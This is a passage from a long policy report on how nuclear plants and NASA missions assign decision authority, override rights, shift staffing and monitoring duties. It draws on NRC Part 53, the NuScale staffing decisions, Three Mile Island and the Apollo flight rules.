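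Older plants could eventually get something similar. K&L Gates notes that the NRC has listed guidance on load following under Parts 50 and 52 as possible future work. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed a 553-page rewrite that affects Parts 50, 52 and 53. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh wanted a final version before the Commission around the end of the year or early in 2027. Any policy that copies the wording of these paragraphs would need to be checked again then.

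### Mission rules

A power plant's rules on authority apply to every shift for decades, while NASA writes many of its authority rules for a single flight, in its flight rules (formerly called mission rules).

Keyser describes three layers of Apollo rules. NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight wrote general rules on how to prepare and review all the others. The director of flight operations, the flight director and their staff wrote the mission's operating policies. Individual flight controllers then wrote the specific rules, each of which gave the response to one failure in one phase of the flight. Together, the rules covered matters such as when to abort, when to switch to an alternative mission, which medical problems would end a flight, and which ground equipment had to be working.

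The rules also set the "go/no-go" points, at which the team decided whether to commit the spacecraft and crew to the next phase. That phase could not begin without a "go", and if the team withheld approval, the crew would fly an alternative mission or come home.

Work on the guidelines started about two years before the first launch of a new programme. Controllers began writing the specific rules about six months before each flight, and began testing them in simulations with the crew about 90 days before. Some rules failed because there wasn't time to carry them out or because the data arrived too late. The controllers rewrote and retested those rules, and kept doing this until lift-off.

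Keyser's best example is a dispute over the Apollo 11 landing. Planners found that for some landing sites, Earth would lose tracking and telemetry (the spacecraft's transmitted readings) while the lander was between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The contractors suggested changing the hardware, the software or the way the lander flew. The programme office rejected new hardware and software because of weight, schedule and cost. The flight controllers considered the data mandatory and wanted the crew to turn the lander so that its antenna pointed at Earth. The crew thought voice contact was enough and did not want their flying restricted, at least until simulations showed that this was necessary.

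The crew eventually agreed to turn the lander if necessary. The simulations then showed that controllers could manage without constant telemetry, provided they had enough data for each go/no-go decision on the way down. Under the final rule, the crew was to abort if the lander lost all telemetry before "low gate", a point roughly 500 feet above the surface, and to carry on and land if it happened below that point.

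The argument was as much about authority as about antennas. Flight controllers who cannot see the lander's condition cannot usefully approve its descent, so the decision about what data they would get also determined how useful their approval would be. Everyone had this argument months before the flight, in meetings and simulators, rather than during the descent, which lasted about twelve minutes.

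In flight, the crew or the controllers first had to recognise that something was wrong. If the failure was about to become catastrophic, they aborted. Otherwise they looked for the source, tried to work around it, and used the rules and alternative mission plans to decide how much of the flight to attempt. Keyser reports that NASA had analysed about 80 percent of Apollo's in-flight problems beforehand and documented a response. The figure comes from NASA's own account and counts large and small problems alike, so it doesn't show how well the rules covered the dangerous ones. Controllers handled the remaining 20 percent with the same reasoning they had used to write the rules. Keyser considered this less desirable because nobody had time to simulate the answer first.

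### Flight director and commander

Most decisions in mission control pass along a chain. Suppose the voltage drops on one of a spacecraft's power lines. Specialists in a support room study the readings and report over a voice link to the flight controller responsible for electrical power, who recommends a response to the flight director. The flight director asks the other controllers whether the response would harm their systems, then decides. The spacecraft communicator reads the decision up to the crew, or a controller sends the command from the ground. Everyone in the chain can object, but only the flight director may decide.

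The International Space Station crew's code of conduct, part of the US regulations in the eCFR's *Space Flight*, divides authority between the flight director and the commander. A flight director is in charge of the station's operations at all times, and the commander carries them out under the flight director's direction and the flight rules. The commander is the highest authority on board, but the flight director is responsible for any matter outside the commander's authority. Commanders may change the crew's daily routine on their own authority to deal with contingencies, do urgent safety work or conduct critical flight operations.

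Different rules cover NASA missions that neither go to the station nor fly under a commercial licence. On these flights the commander has "absolute authority" to do whatever the commander judges necessary, including using physical force, to keep order, keep those on board safe and protect the spacecraft. The commander answers to the flight director except in emergencies.

Distance may explain the difference, although the regulation does not give that as the reason. The station is close enough for the flight director to be in contact almost all the time, while a crew behind the Moon cannot reach anyone on Earth. Both sets of rules provide for an order of succession, named before the flight, in case the commander can no longer serve. On the missions with an "absolute" commander, the NASA Administrator or a delegate decides whether the commander is unfit, so the crew cannot formally make that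 decision itself.

The station's code also contains an unusually clear right of refusal. Crew members often take part in medical experiments, and each may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. If an experiment endangers a crew member or the mission, the review board that approved it, the crew's surgeon, the flight director or the commander may each stop it. Each of these decisions is final, which is sensible because wrongly continuing an experiment could kill someone, while wrongly stopping one loses some data.

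### Overriding a spacecraft

A commander's authority has little effect if the controls don't respond. NASA deals with this through human-rating, the process of certifying that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. NASA (2023) moved the technical requirements unchanged from a procedural document, NPR 8705.2, into a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29.

The standard requires that the crew be able to manually override "higher level software control and automation", such as automated aborts and automatic changes of configuration or mode. The requirement does not apply where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event, broadly one that kills or permanently disables someone on board. The programme that builds the spacecraft determines these exceptions with NASA's independent technical authorities and records them in its certification plan.

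NASA's requirement for manual flying is stricter. The crew must be able to point the spacecraft and steer it along any path that its flight control system can achieve. Choosing from options that the automatic guidance has worked out does not count. NASA allows one main exception, for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, when the forces on the rocket leave so little room to maneuver that a pilot could only follow the guidance.

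The right to command a launch abort and the right to override one can belong to different parties. If the spacecraft detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, it must start the abort automatically, because a person would be too slow. The crew and ground control must also be able to start an abort, since each is likely to have more data than the abort system. A means of overriding an automatic abort is required only for the crew.

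NASA limits people as well. The spacecraft must survive at least one accidental action by any operator, including controllers on Earth, without a catastrophe, even when another system has already failed. So a single wrong keystroke in mission control should not kill the crew, whatever the controller's authority.

Nuclear power plants, by contrast, make it harder for people to cancel an automatic safety action. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that NRC regulations make binding, requires that operators be able to start a reactor's safety systems by hand. Once a protective action has started, it should run to completion, and operators must take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. A mistaken reactor shutdown is expensive but safe, so there is little to gain from letting operators cancel one quickly. A mistaken launch abort, however, is itself dangerous because it pulls the crew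 away from a healthy rocket at high speed.

### A proposal to plan authority as a network

Mission rules assign authority one failure at a time. In *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007) proposed planning authority across a whole programme, before engineers finished designing the spacecraft. Their work was for Constellation, NASA's later cancelled plan to return people to the Moon. Their "control authority architecture" is a set of rules for who or what makes each decision in each phase of a mission, and when that authority passes to someone or something else.

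They broke a decision into seven steps: sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing. A person or computer, on the ground or in flight, could take most of the steps, which produces a very large number of possible routes. They narrowed these to four:

| Name | How it works |
|---|---|
| Ground crew | Ground computers analyse the data; people on Earth decide and send the command |
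| Flight crew | The onboard computer analyses the data; the astronauts decide and act |
| No computer | Astronauts report what they see; people on Earth analyse it and decide; astronauts act |
| Computer only | The onboard computer proposes a decision; the astronauts confirm it |

(The last name is misleading, since the astronauts keep the right to approve.)

To compare the routes, the team drew a tree of the events in a mission phase, with a probability for each hardware failure and each wrong decision. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding up all the paths that end in the same outcome gives the chance of that outcome. As an invented example, suppose the crew makes a wrong navigation decision 1 time in 100, and a later check misses the error half the time. If a missed error means losing the crew, this path adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the risk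 of losing the crew. If the only other path to that outcome has a probability of 0.002, the total risk is 0.007, or 7 in 1,000.

Computers did better at routine work, while people, usually with a computer's help, did better when something unexpected happened. Choosing the best route for each decision gave a lower chance of losing the crew than using any one route throughout.

Alemany and colleagues modelled a ground team making three decisions: a navigation check for a crew on its way to the Moon, a fault in spacewalk equipment at the outpost, and the choice of a rover's path. The team got nearly all of them right when they came one at a time. When all three came at once, it still handled the navigation check well, because that had first priority, but did worse on the other two. Passing those two to backup routes restored most of the lost performance. Astronauts in the model also became worse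 at driving the rover after months without practice, which suggests handing authority back and forth during a mission.

The numbers are weak evidence. Real data were hard to find, so the team used placeholder estimates and arbitrary units of time, and the model's results depend on plausible guesses. The paper also contradicts itself on the flight to the Moon, ranking the flight crew above the computer in one place and below it in another.

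The architecture's form is still worth borrowing. For every decision, it lists a first choice, an order of backups and a condition for switching between them. Section 53.740 accepts a protection system, a control system or an operator as the one that refuses, but it sets no order among them, so a plant with all three must decide which acts first and what happens if one is busy.

### Blame without control

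All these rules assign each decision to a named person, or at least a job title. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has argued that this can go badly wrong, because the human nearest to a failure in a highly automated system can end up taking the blame, even though they may have had very little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. In a 2019 paper, Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

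At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the plant and cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission that investigated found that their actions were the main factor in turning a minor failure into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. The operators had full authority over the pumps but no reliable way of knowing that water was escaping.

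It is therefore fair to judge a role policy by whether each person it names has the information, equipment and time to use the right it gives them. Some rules in this section meet that test better than others.

The old consent rule matches responsibility with authority, since the operator at the controls answers for the reactor's power and can stop anyone else from changing it. The emergency exception does the same by letting the senior operator, who must protect the public, legally break rules that would prevent that. So does a smaller rule about moving fuel in the reactor, which appears in both sections. The person supervising the work must be present, and the company may not give that person any other duties, which makes it harder for the supervision to become nominal. Section 53.740 drops this requirement at plants that refuel while running, where fuel moves routinely.

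Paragraph (e) is worse because it leaves a licensed operator responsible for monitoring but takes away the right to approve the actions being monitored. If an auxiliary operator opens the wrong valve and the power jumps, investigators will ask why the licensed operator was slow to respond, and may not ask why the auxiliary operator didn't have to call first.

Load following is harder to judge. When software refuses demands, the rule doesn't expect an operator to do so, which is better than giving the job to someone who could never have acted in time. But operators hold personal licences that require them to obey all applicable NRC rules and orders, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw, so the NRC can act against an individual as well as the company. If the software accepts a demand it should have rejected while a licensed operator sits nearby, it would be easy to blame the operator.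 A company can guard against this by stating in writing that the operator is not responsible for refusing demands and naming who is responsible for the software's limits.

NASA's ban on menu-style manual control directly defends against the crumple zone, because it prevents a manufacturer from offering a crew a choice between the computer's options and calling that pilot control. The standard also notes that crews cannot safely fly by hand without displays, windows or another way to know what the spacecraft is doing. The station's code offers weaker protection. It makes the commander "solely accountable" to the flight director for the success of the mission's activities, even though the commander works to the flight director's plan and other crew members control some of the equipment and tasks. The commander's freedom to act in a contingency reduces this mismatch but does not remove it.

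The names should still be included, because Keyser's warning about undefined authority holds and people would also look for somebody to blame after an accident with nobody in charge. The table below gives one decision from each case and who holds each of the four rights, with an added column for what those people need. The plant row is one arrangement that paragraph (f) would permit, and a company could choose another. The crew's commands in the NASA row come from the human-rating standard, which requires that a crew be able to monitor an approaching uncrewed spacecraft and order it to hold, continue or break off.

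| Decision | May command | Must approve | May override | May refuse | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Part 53 plant changes its output on a signal from the grid | The grid's signal, through the control software | Nobody, for each change | Licensed operator, by switching to manual | Control software, at fixed limits; licensed operator, at any time | A display of the demand, the current limit and each refusal; a manual switch within reach |
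| An uncrewed cargo ship approaches a crewed spacecraft | The ship's own software, following the agreed plan | Flight director, at each go/no-go point | Crew, by ordering the ship to hold or break off | Flight director, by giving a "no-go"; commander, in an emergency | Live data on the ship's path; a working command link; enough distance left to stop |

The plant row should keep the word "nobody" because an empty cell could mean either that no approval is needed or that the author forgot to decide. Two people on the same shift could read a blank differently.

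## Setting how many people are on duty and how they qualify

Every right in a role policy needs a qualified person on shift, day and night, to exercise it. For plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52, an NRC table sets the minimum number of licensed people on shift. A company that applies under Part 53 works out its own number and must persuade the NRC that it is enough.

### The table

The table is in section 50.54(m), which the NRC published in July 1983 as part of its response to Three Mile Island. Before the accident, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the regulations required only an operator or senior operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1980 the NRC began requiring at least two senior operators on site unless the reactor was in cold shutdown. One of them could then stay in the control room while the shift supervisor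 walked around the plant.

The figures below come from the NRC's 2005 *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* staffing rules. Each cell gives the number of senior operators, then the number of operators. A reactor counts as running unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling.

| Reactors running | One reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, three control rooms |
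|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | n/a | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5, or 2 + 4 if both share a control room | 3 + 5 |
| Three | n/a | n/a | n/a | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

These people must be on site, but they need not all be in the control room. A running reactor needs a senior operator in the room and another licensed person at the controls, so the other two people at a single-reactor plant may be elsewhere on site. The 2005 guidance infers that the totals include one more person than is needed to run the plant, in case something happens to one of the others.

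An inspector can check the table by counting, and a company that is short of money or staff can't dispute the numbers. But the table fits only one kind of plant. It has no entry for a fourth reactor or for a third reactor in the same control room, and it covers only two jobs. In its 2026 guidance, the NRC accepts that the numbers could be too high or too low for a plant licensed under Part 53.

A legal minimum can also become the normal staffing level. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing* summarises a study of shift staffing that Brookhaven National Laboratory did for the NRC in the 1990s. At every plant surveyed, the technical specifications required exactly the legal minimum of licensed staff. The companies had not used a systematic method to work out how many people their own plants needed, although such methods existed.

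The NRC has not adopted its July 2026 proposal to rewrite Part 50 or its September proposal on licensing control-room staff, so existing plants must still meet the figures in the table.

### Four minutes at Shearon Harris

A plant can have enough people on site and still have too few in the control room. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes a case at Shearon Harris, a plant in North Carolina. On 28 November 1994, both reactor operators left the control room for about four minutes while the reactor was at power. One senior operator remained with three unlicensed trainees, who were at the reactor controls, the controls for the rest of the plant and the senior operator's desk. Eventually the trainee at the controls for the rest of the plant realised that no licensed operator was supervising him, and the senior operator paged a reactor operator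 to come back.

The plant was one licensed person short at the controls, although the trainees were not doing any licensed work at the time. Someone was at every position, which may be why nobody noticed the shortage sooner.

The notice lists seven such lapses between 1992 and 1994, lasting from a few seconds to 22 minutes. In the longest, at the Byron plant in Illinois, the operators did not realise their senior operator had gone until someone contacted the control room to speak to a supervisor. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, two senior operators left by different doors, each thinking the other was staying. A larger crew would not necessarily have prevented that, since each already believed there was one person to spare.

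The companies blamed human error, poor communication and mistaken beliefs that staffing was adequate, among other causes. They responded with discipline, training, and clips or bands on security cards to remind operators not to leave. In some cases the NRC took enforcement action against individual operators as well as the companies.

### A number the company has to justify

Part 53 replaces the table with the staffing plan. If a plant depends on its operators in an accident, section 53.730(f) requires the company to describe how its proposed staff numbers, positions and qualifications will maintain the plant's safety functions in every mode of operation. The company must support the description with human factors analyses.

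The NRC's reviewers use an 11-step procedure that the agency first wrote for companies seeking exemptions from the table. They establish what the company is asking for and how it plans to run the plant, then identify the conditions that would strain the crew most. Next they check experience at similar plants, the function allocation, the tasks, the jobs and the staffing plan, and they can ask for more data. They then review the simulator tests of the proposed crew, which the 2005 guidance calls the most important step, and make a decision.

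The invented tube rupture example shows how such an analysis can determine how many operators are needed. An operator who also had to approve valve tests needed 9 minutes to deal with the rupture but had only 8. If a second operator takes over the valve tests, the first needs 7 minutes again. This gives the company a reason for a second post, and a reviewer can trace the post to the work that requires it.

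A staffing plan can therefore fit a plant unlike any considered when the table was written, and it can require more people as well as fewer. The main weakness is that the company supplies the analysis and saves money if the staffing number is low.

The plan is also harder for outsiders to follow. In comments on the draft rule, New York State's energy research agency objected that company-specific plans would make it difficult for states and the public to understand what a plant had to do. The NRC (2026) replied that the approved plans would be public and similarly organised. But it also accepted a request from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, to drop a requirement for specific numbers of support staff. The plan must still account for their work, but inspectors will have no headcount to check for those staff.

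Another commenter wanted one person on each shift to have authority over everything happening at the plant. The NRC rejected this as overly restrictive. Section 50.54(m) does require something similar, a senior operator "assigned responsibility for overall plant operation" whenever there is fuel in any reactor. A company using Part 53 would still be wise to name such a person, given Keyser's warning about unsettled authority.

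### NuScale

The best-documented attempt to replace the table with analysis began before Part 53 existed. NuScale Power, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, called modules, run from one control room. The table has no entry for such a plant. Under the 2005 guidance, section 50.54(m) requires at least one operator at the controls for each reactor, so 12 running modules would need 12 people at the controls and a senior operator in the room, or 13 in all.

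In September 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators instead, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The crew would consist of a shift manager, a control room supervisor, a shift technical advisor and three reactor operators. To support this number, the company put two trained crews through a set of scenarios on a control room simulator and measured their performance, according to a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The six-person crew became part of the design that the NRC certified.

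NuScale then ran a second simulator exercise to justify a crew half that size. The revised plan has a minimum of one operator and two senior operators for up to 12 modules, according to a table in NuScale's reply to NRC staff questions. It has no shift technical advisor. Each licensed person would cover an average of four modules, up from two under the first plan. The NRC approved the plan, and its list for NuScale's newer US460 design, *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, dates the approved version 2 June 2021.

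This approval did not remove the legal requirements. According to the NRC staff's safety evaluation, the owner of a NuScale plant would use the plan to support a request for an exemption, either from section 50.54(m) or from the special staffing rules in the design's certification. The NRC accepted the three-person crew in 2021 but did not publish the certification, with its six-person crew, until January 2023.

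Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for the smaller crew. In the cover letter to its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020), NuScale asked the NRC to withhold the full version from the public as proprietary. The company also designed the plant, the simulator and the tests, and the first exercise used only two crews, a small sample. Besides the simulator results, NRC staff considered the analysis of the crew's tasks, the display design, the training, how few actions operators need to take, and the time available to call for help.

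Most of those reasons are specific to NuScale's plant. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, Dennis Bley, a member of the advisory committee, agreed that NuScale could do without the advisor but called this a "narrow agreement" limited to that plant's systems and practices. A developer with a different reactor can copy NuScale's method but would have to produce its own evidence for a crew of three.

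### The engineer who advises the shift

The shift technical advisor, the post that NuScale dropped, also dates from the aftermath of Three Mile Island, when the NRC wanted each shift to have someone who could help it recognise and diagnose unusual events. In 1985 it let companies either appoint a separate advisor or give the job to a senior operator with the right engineering background. In a 1989 policy statement, the Commission explained that it wanted a degree because training and procedures cannot cover every situation, and it thought people who had studied science or engineering would be better at working out the cause of an event nobody had planned for.

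An extra person on duty can also catch the operators' mistakes. In one of the 1994 lapses, at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, every licensed operator left the area around the controls while the reactor was at full power. The shift technical advisor, who had no operator's licence, noticed and told the last one to go back. The area was without a licensed operator for no more than ten seconds.

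Margaret Doane, then the agency's most senior staff official, told the Commission in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021) that approving a crew without a shift technical advisor was a "first-of-a-kind approach". Part 53 has since loosened the requirement for an advisor at every plant that uses the rule. The company must explain how the shift will have access to engineering expertise in all conditions, but the engineer does not have to be on the crew or on site.

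Reviewers have to check where the engineer will be, how the shift will reach them, what plant data they can see and how quickly they will respond. Response time ends when an on-site engineer reaches the operators or when an off-site engineer answers the request. An engineer who answers the phone within a minute still has to find out what the plant has been doing for the past hour, and the response time doesn't include that work. Access to live plant data therefore matters at least as much as a quick answer.

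The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that better-trained operators and better control rooms had made the shift technical advisor unnecessary, and that the rule should not require a four-year degree. The NRC left the qualifications unchanged but agreed that the new role differs from that of the shift technical advisor, because it expects operators at Part 53 plants to have to take very few important actions during an accident.

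The looser requirement, which allows the engineer to be remote, is reasonable for a plant that can stay safe for days without human action. But it also applies to Part 53 plants that depend on their operators, where a remote engineer could respond too late. The staffing review should catch this by comparing the engineer's response time with the time available in an accident.

### Operators without individual licences

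The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) reports that some developers of very small reactors have proposed having no licensed operators. Part 53 settled on a compromise, the generally licensed reactor operator. The rule itself grants the licence to anyone who holds a suitable job at a qualifying plant and meets the conditions, so nobody applies and the NRC does not issue licences individually.

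To qualify, a plant must meet all five criteria in section 53.800, which CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, carries in full. In plain terms:

1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on people to deal with an accident.
2. The risk assessment shows the same for the full range of events analysed.
3. The function allocation does not rely on human action for any function that safety requires.
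4. The plant's response relies only on features that a credible human error could not disable, and that would not need someone to work them by hand if equipment failed.
5. The plant needs no important human action to have adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

Under the fourth criterion, a designer has to show both that people are unnecessary and that they can't do much harm. For example, a worker might leave a bypass valve closed after maintenance. If that mistake is credible and nothing guards against it, the plant fails the test, even though its operators have nothing to do in an accident.

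The operators still have a substantial job. Under section 53.805 they must be able to:

- do administrative work, such as applying the technical specifications and judging whether equipment is fit for use;
- control maintenance and changes to the plant's configuration;
- keep radioactive releases within limits;
- understand plant data and evaluate an emergency;
- shut the reactor down;
- send out and direct operations and maintenance staff;
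- carry out their part of the emergency plan;
- notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities.

A shift supervisor does most of this work. The staffing plan has to provide enough of these operators to monitor the reactors continuously and to have somebody responsible for the plant at all times.

New York's agency opposed the new class of operators and wanted them to hold a licence similar to other operators' and meet similar medical standards. The NRC replied that they do hold a licence, and that medical rules are stricter at other plants because operators there help fulfil safety functions. Generally licensed operators are still subject to drug and alcohol rules, and the company has to send the NRC their names every year. The NRC's reply is sound for the reactor but less convincing for the rest of the job, because if the approved shift is one person and that person collapses, nobody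 is left to evaluate an emergency or call the authorities.

One industry comment doubted that the new class would save much effort. The NRC replied that companies would no longer have to manage medical examinations, applications and renewals, and cited its own estimate of about $2 million in savings per facility. The trade body also proposed a time limit, such as 72 hours, after which a plant could count on human help and still qualify. The NRC rejected the limit as arbitrary. To qualify, a plant has to reach a safe end state without any credited human action, however long that takes.

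The NRC's answers on software are harder to reconcile. A commenter asked the agency to name digital controls as an acceptable way to meet the fourth criterion, and the NRC declined because this would not meet the rule's intent. Elsewhere in the same document, it lets applicants choose whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. A developer could conclude that software may help a plant qualify, but that being digital is no evidence that human error couldn't defeat it. The first applicant to depend heavily on software will have to settle with the NRC how much proof is enough.

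### Getting a licence and keeping it

Each operator at a plant licensed under Part 50 or 52 has to pass an examination. According to the 2021 NRC paper, the examination at the time began with a written test of 75 questions, with 25 more for senior operators. Candidates then did a walkthrough of 14 to 16 tasks, depending on the licence, and at least two simulator scenarios. They also needed to have made at least five significant changes to reactivity at the controls.

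Part 53 keeps individual licences for plants that depend on their operators but lets each company design its own examination programme. The NRC approves the programme and each initial examination, then either gives the examination itself or lets the company do it. These operators must pass a requalification examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails cannot perform licensed duties until they retrain and pass a retake. For generally licensed operators, the NRC approves the programme but not each examination, and the company proposes how often they requalify.

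Operators can pass every examination and still be out of practice, so the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, a section of Part 55, requires those at existing power plants to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return, including a full tour of the plant and every required shift handover.

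This requirement is small. Someone who works 1,700 hours a year works about 425 in a quarter, so 60 hours is roughly a seventh of the job. It suits managers and instructors who want to keep their licences active. The rule counts time on shift regardless of what happens during it, so an operator can meet it by watching a reactor run steadily under automatic control for five shifts, which gives little practice at the tasks Bainbridge worried about.

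Part 53 drops the fixed hours, and each company proposes a proficiency programme instead. Generally licensed operators may use a simulator to stay proficient, but the NRC does not allow this for individually licensed ones. Simulators are better for practising rare failures, while real shifts keep operators familiar with the current state of their own plant, so a sensible programme for either group would include both.

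### How many people a post takes

Far fewer people are on shift at any time than are on the payroll. A year has 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. If each person works 1,700 of them on shift, after holidays, sickness and training, staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 ÷ 1,700, or about 5.2 people. The table below applies this calculation to the crews described above.

| Crew | Posts | Hours to cover in a year | People needed |
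|---|---|---|---|
| One generally licensed operator, if the NRC approved a shift of one | 1 | 8,760 | 6 |
| NuScale's later plan | 3 | 26,280 | 16 |
| One running reactor under section 50.54(m) | 4 | 35,040 | 21 |
| NuScale's first plan | 6 | 52,560 | 31 |

By this estimate, halving the NuScale crew eliminates 15 jobs for as long as the plant runs, which explains why companies will pay for years of analysis to remove a position.

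An operator may not fill a senior operator's post. Covering the two senior posts at the single-reactor plant takes 10.3 people, so its 21 people would have to include at least 11 senior operators.

The NRC's standard review plan, which its staff use to assess applications, calls for enough licensed people for at least five shift rotations. For a crew of four, that is 20 people. If each worked 1,700 hours a year, they would cover 34,000 of the 35,040 hours needed to keep four people on duty around the clock. Covering the other 1,040 hours would take 52 hours of overtime per person per year.

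With 21 people, the plant has 660 hours to spare, but one operator's absence for six months of sick leave would remove 850. Section 50.54(m) allows temporary shortfalls only within the limits in the plant's technical specifications, so colleagues would have to cover most of the gap. If the absence included a whole calendar quarter, the operator would need those 40 supervised hours before taking a post again.

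## Stating what supervisors must watch, report and hand over

A crew can misread the plant even when a qualified person fills every post on the shift. Role policies therefore set awareness duties, which specify where people must be, what they must look at and how often, and what they must say aloud, write down and pass to the next shift. Many of these duties at American plants, and many of the displays that make them possible, date from the accident at Three Mile Island.

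### The light at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Heat built up, the pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let some steam out. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. Once the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system signalled the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

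Engineers had connected the valve's light on the control panel to the signal to open the valve, not to the valve itself. The light went out when the signal stopped, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut.

They also misjudged the amount of water in the reactor. No instrument measured it directly, so crews judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's pipework that controls the pressure. Normally the two rise and fall together. But the open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, and as the pressure dropped, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the tank. The level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

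Several readings contradicted the light. The pipe leading away from the valve was hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks and the operators were used to high temperatures there. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were behind the main panels. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that listed them fell far behind. Somebody closed a backup valve in the same line at 6:22, but about half the core melted. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, while according to another account, a phone call from the reactor's manufacturer prompted it.

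In one respect the crew had followed good practice, which is to trust an instrument unless there is evidence against it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still gives that advice in its guide to running a plant, but it adds that operators should check other indications whenever a reading surprises them and confirm the result of anything they do remotely. An operator who closes a valve to stop a flow should check that the indicator shows the valve closed, and then that the flow has stopped.

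That advice covers actions an operator takes. At Three Mile Island, the control system was supposed to close the valve, and nobody had a clear duty to check that the valve had closed. A policy for a highly automated plant has to require checks on the software's actions too, at least for the few whose failure would matter most.

After the accident, the NRC required plants to show the true position of relief valves, display how close the reactor's water was to boiling, and bring the most important safety readings together on one console. It also required crews to use checklists at shift changes and a second person to verify the positions of important valves. The NRC added the valve check because two closed valves had kept emergency feedwater out of the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident, and the operators had not noticed.

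### What designers must supply

An instruction to watch something is useless if no instrument measures it. Part 53 therefore gives designers a duty that matches the operators'. The table compares what went wrong in 1979 with what section 53.730(b) in the eCFR requires of new designs.

| Three Mile Island | Part 53 |
|---|---|
| The light followed the signal to the relief valve | Direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed, where a barrier that matters to safety has them |
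| Two closed valves blocked emergency feedwater | Automatic indication of which safety systems are working and which are bypassed |
| No instrument measured the water in the reactor | Instruments for the state of the core, including possible damage, and for the temperatures and levels that matter to cooling |
| Radioactive water left the reactor building unnoticed | Leak detection in systems that pass through the barriers against a release, and radiation monitoring inside the plant |

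The rule also covers operators who may not sit in a control room. At a self-reliant-mitigation facility, the design must give the generally licensed operators what they need for emergency work, including plant data and a way to send out staff. Licensed operators at every Part 53 plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location". If the operator of a small plant walks around the site, the designer therefore has to make the displays and the shutdown control reachable from wherever that operator is allowed to go.

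Part 53 specifies what information a plant must be able to show, but the company still has to decide which readings supervisors must check. In the earlier example of the failing feedwater pump, a supervisor who read only the water level each hour would find nothing wrong until the valve was fully open, so the written duty has to include checking the valve position.

### Where to be and what to look at

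Section 50.54(k) requires a licensed person to be "at the controls" of a running reactor, a phrase that can be read in several ways. The NRC explains it in Regulatory Guide 1.114. Early revisions include *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976). The current revision, announced in the NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2008), also covers senior operators in the control room. Plants don't have to follow the guide, but the NRC accepts the practices of those that do.

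Under the guide, the operator at the controls needs an unobstructed view of the panels and must be able to reach them. The operator should not routinely go behind the panels, where the displays are out of sight. In an emergency the operator may step away briefly to check an alarm or correct something, but must stay inside the control room. The guide also recommends that each plant define the permitted area in its procedures, preferably with a sketch. With a sketch, a plant can easily check whether its licensed operators were out of position, as they were for ten seconds at H. B. Robinson in 1994, without arguing about whether they were paying attention.

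The IAEA wants operators to check important readings periodically, for example every hour, even when a computer records the same numbers. If a reading drifts, someone should analyse the trend. Supervisors should keep log-writing and similar chores short, so that operators are not away from the panels for long. They should also watch for operators who have too little to do, because boredom harms alertness.

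During a disturbance, the supervisor must make sure the crew keeps monitoring readings that the disturbance should not affect. Where several reactors share a control room, the operators of the unaffected reactors should keep watching them. This is easy to arrange with one operator per reactor but much harder with NuScale's minimum crew of three for up to 12 modules, because a serious fault in one module could occupy two operators and leave the third watching the other eleven.

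Alarms come with duties of their own. Under the IAEA guide:

- An operator announces an unexpected alarm aloud and logs it.
- The crew treats every alarm as genuine until other readings show otherwise.
- Whoever acknowledges an alarm scans all the panels, in case another one came on at the same moment.
- The crew keeps a visible record of alarms that someone has switched off or that no longer work, and has another way to watch whatever those alarms covered.
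- In an emergency, checking the safety functions comes before working through the alarms.

The last item addresses situations like the accident at Three Mile Island. Instead of answering a hundred questions, the crew has to determine only whether water is reaching the core and whether it is staying there.

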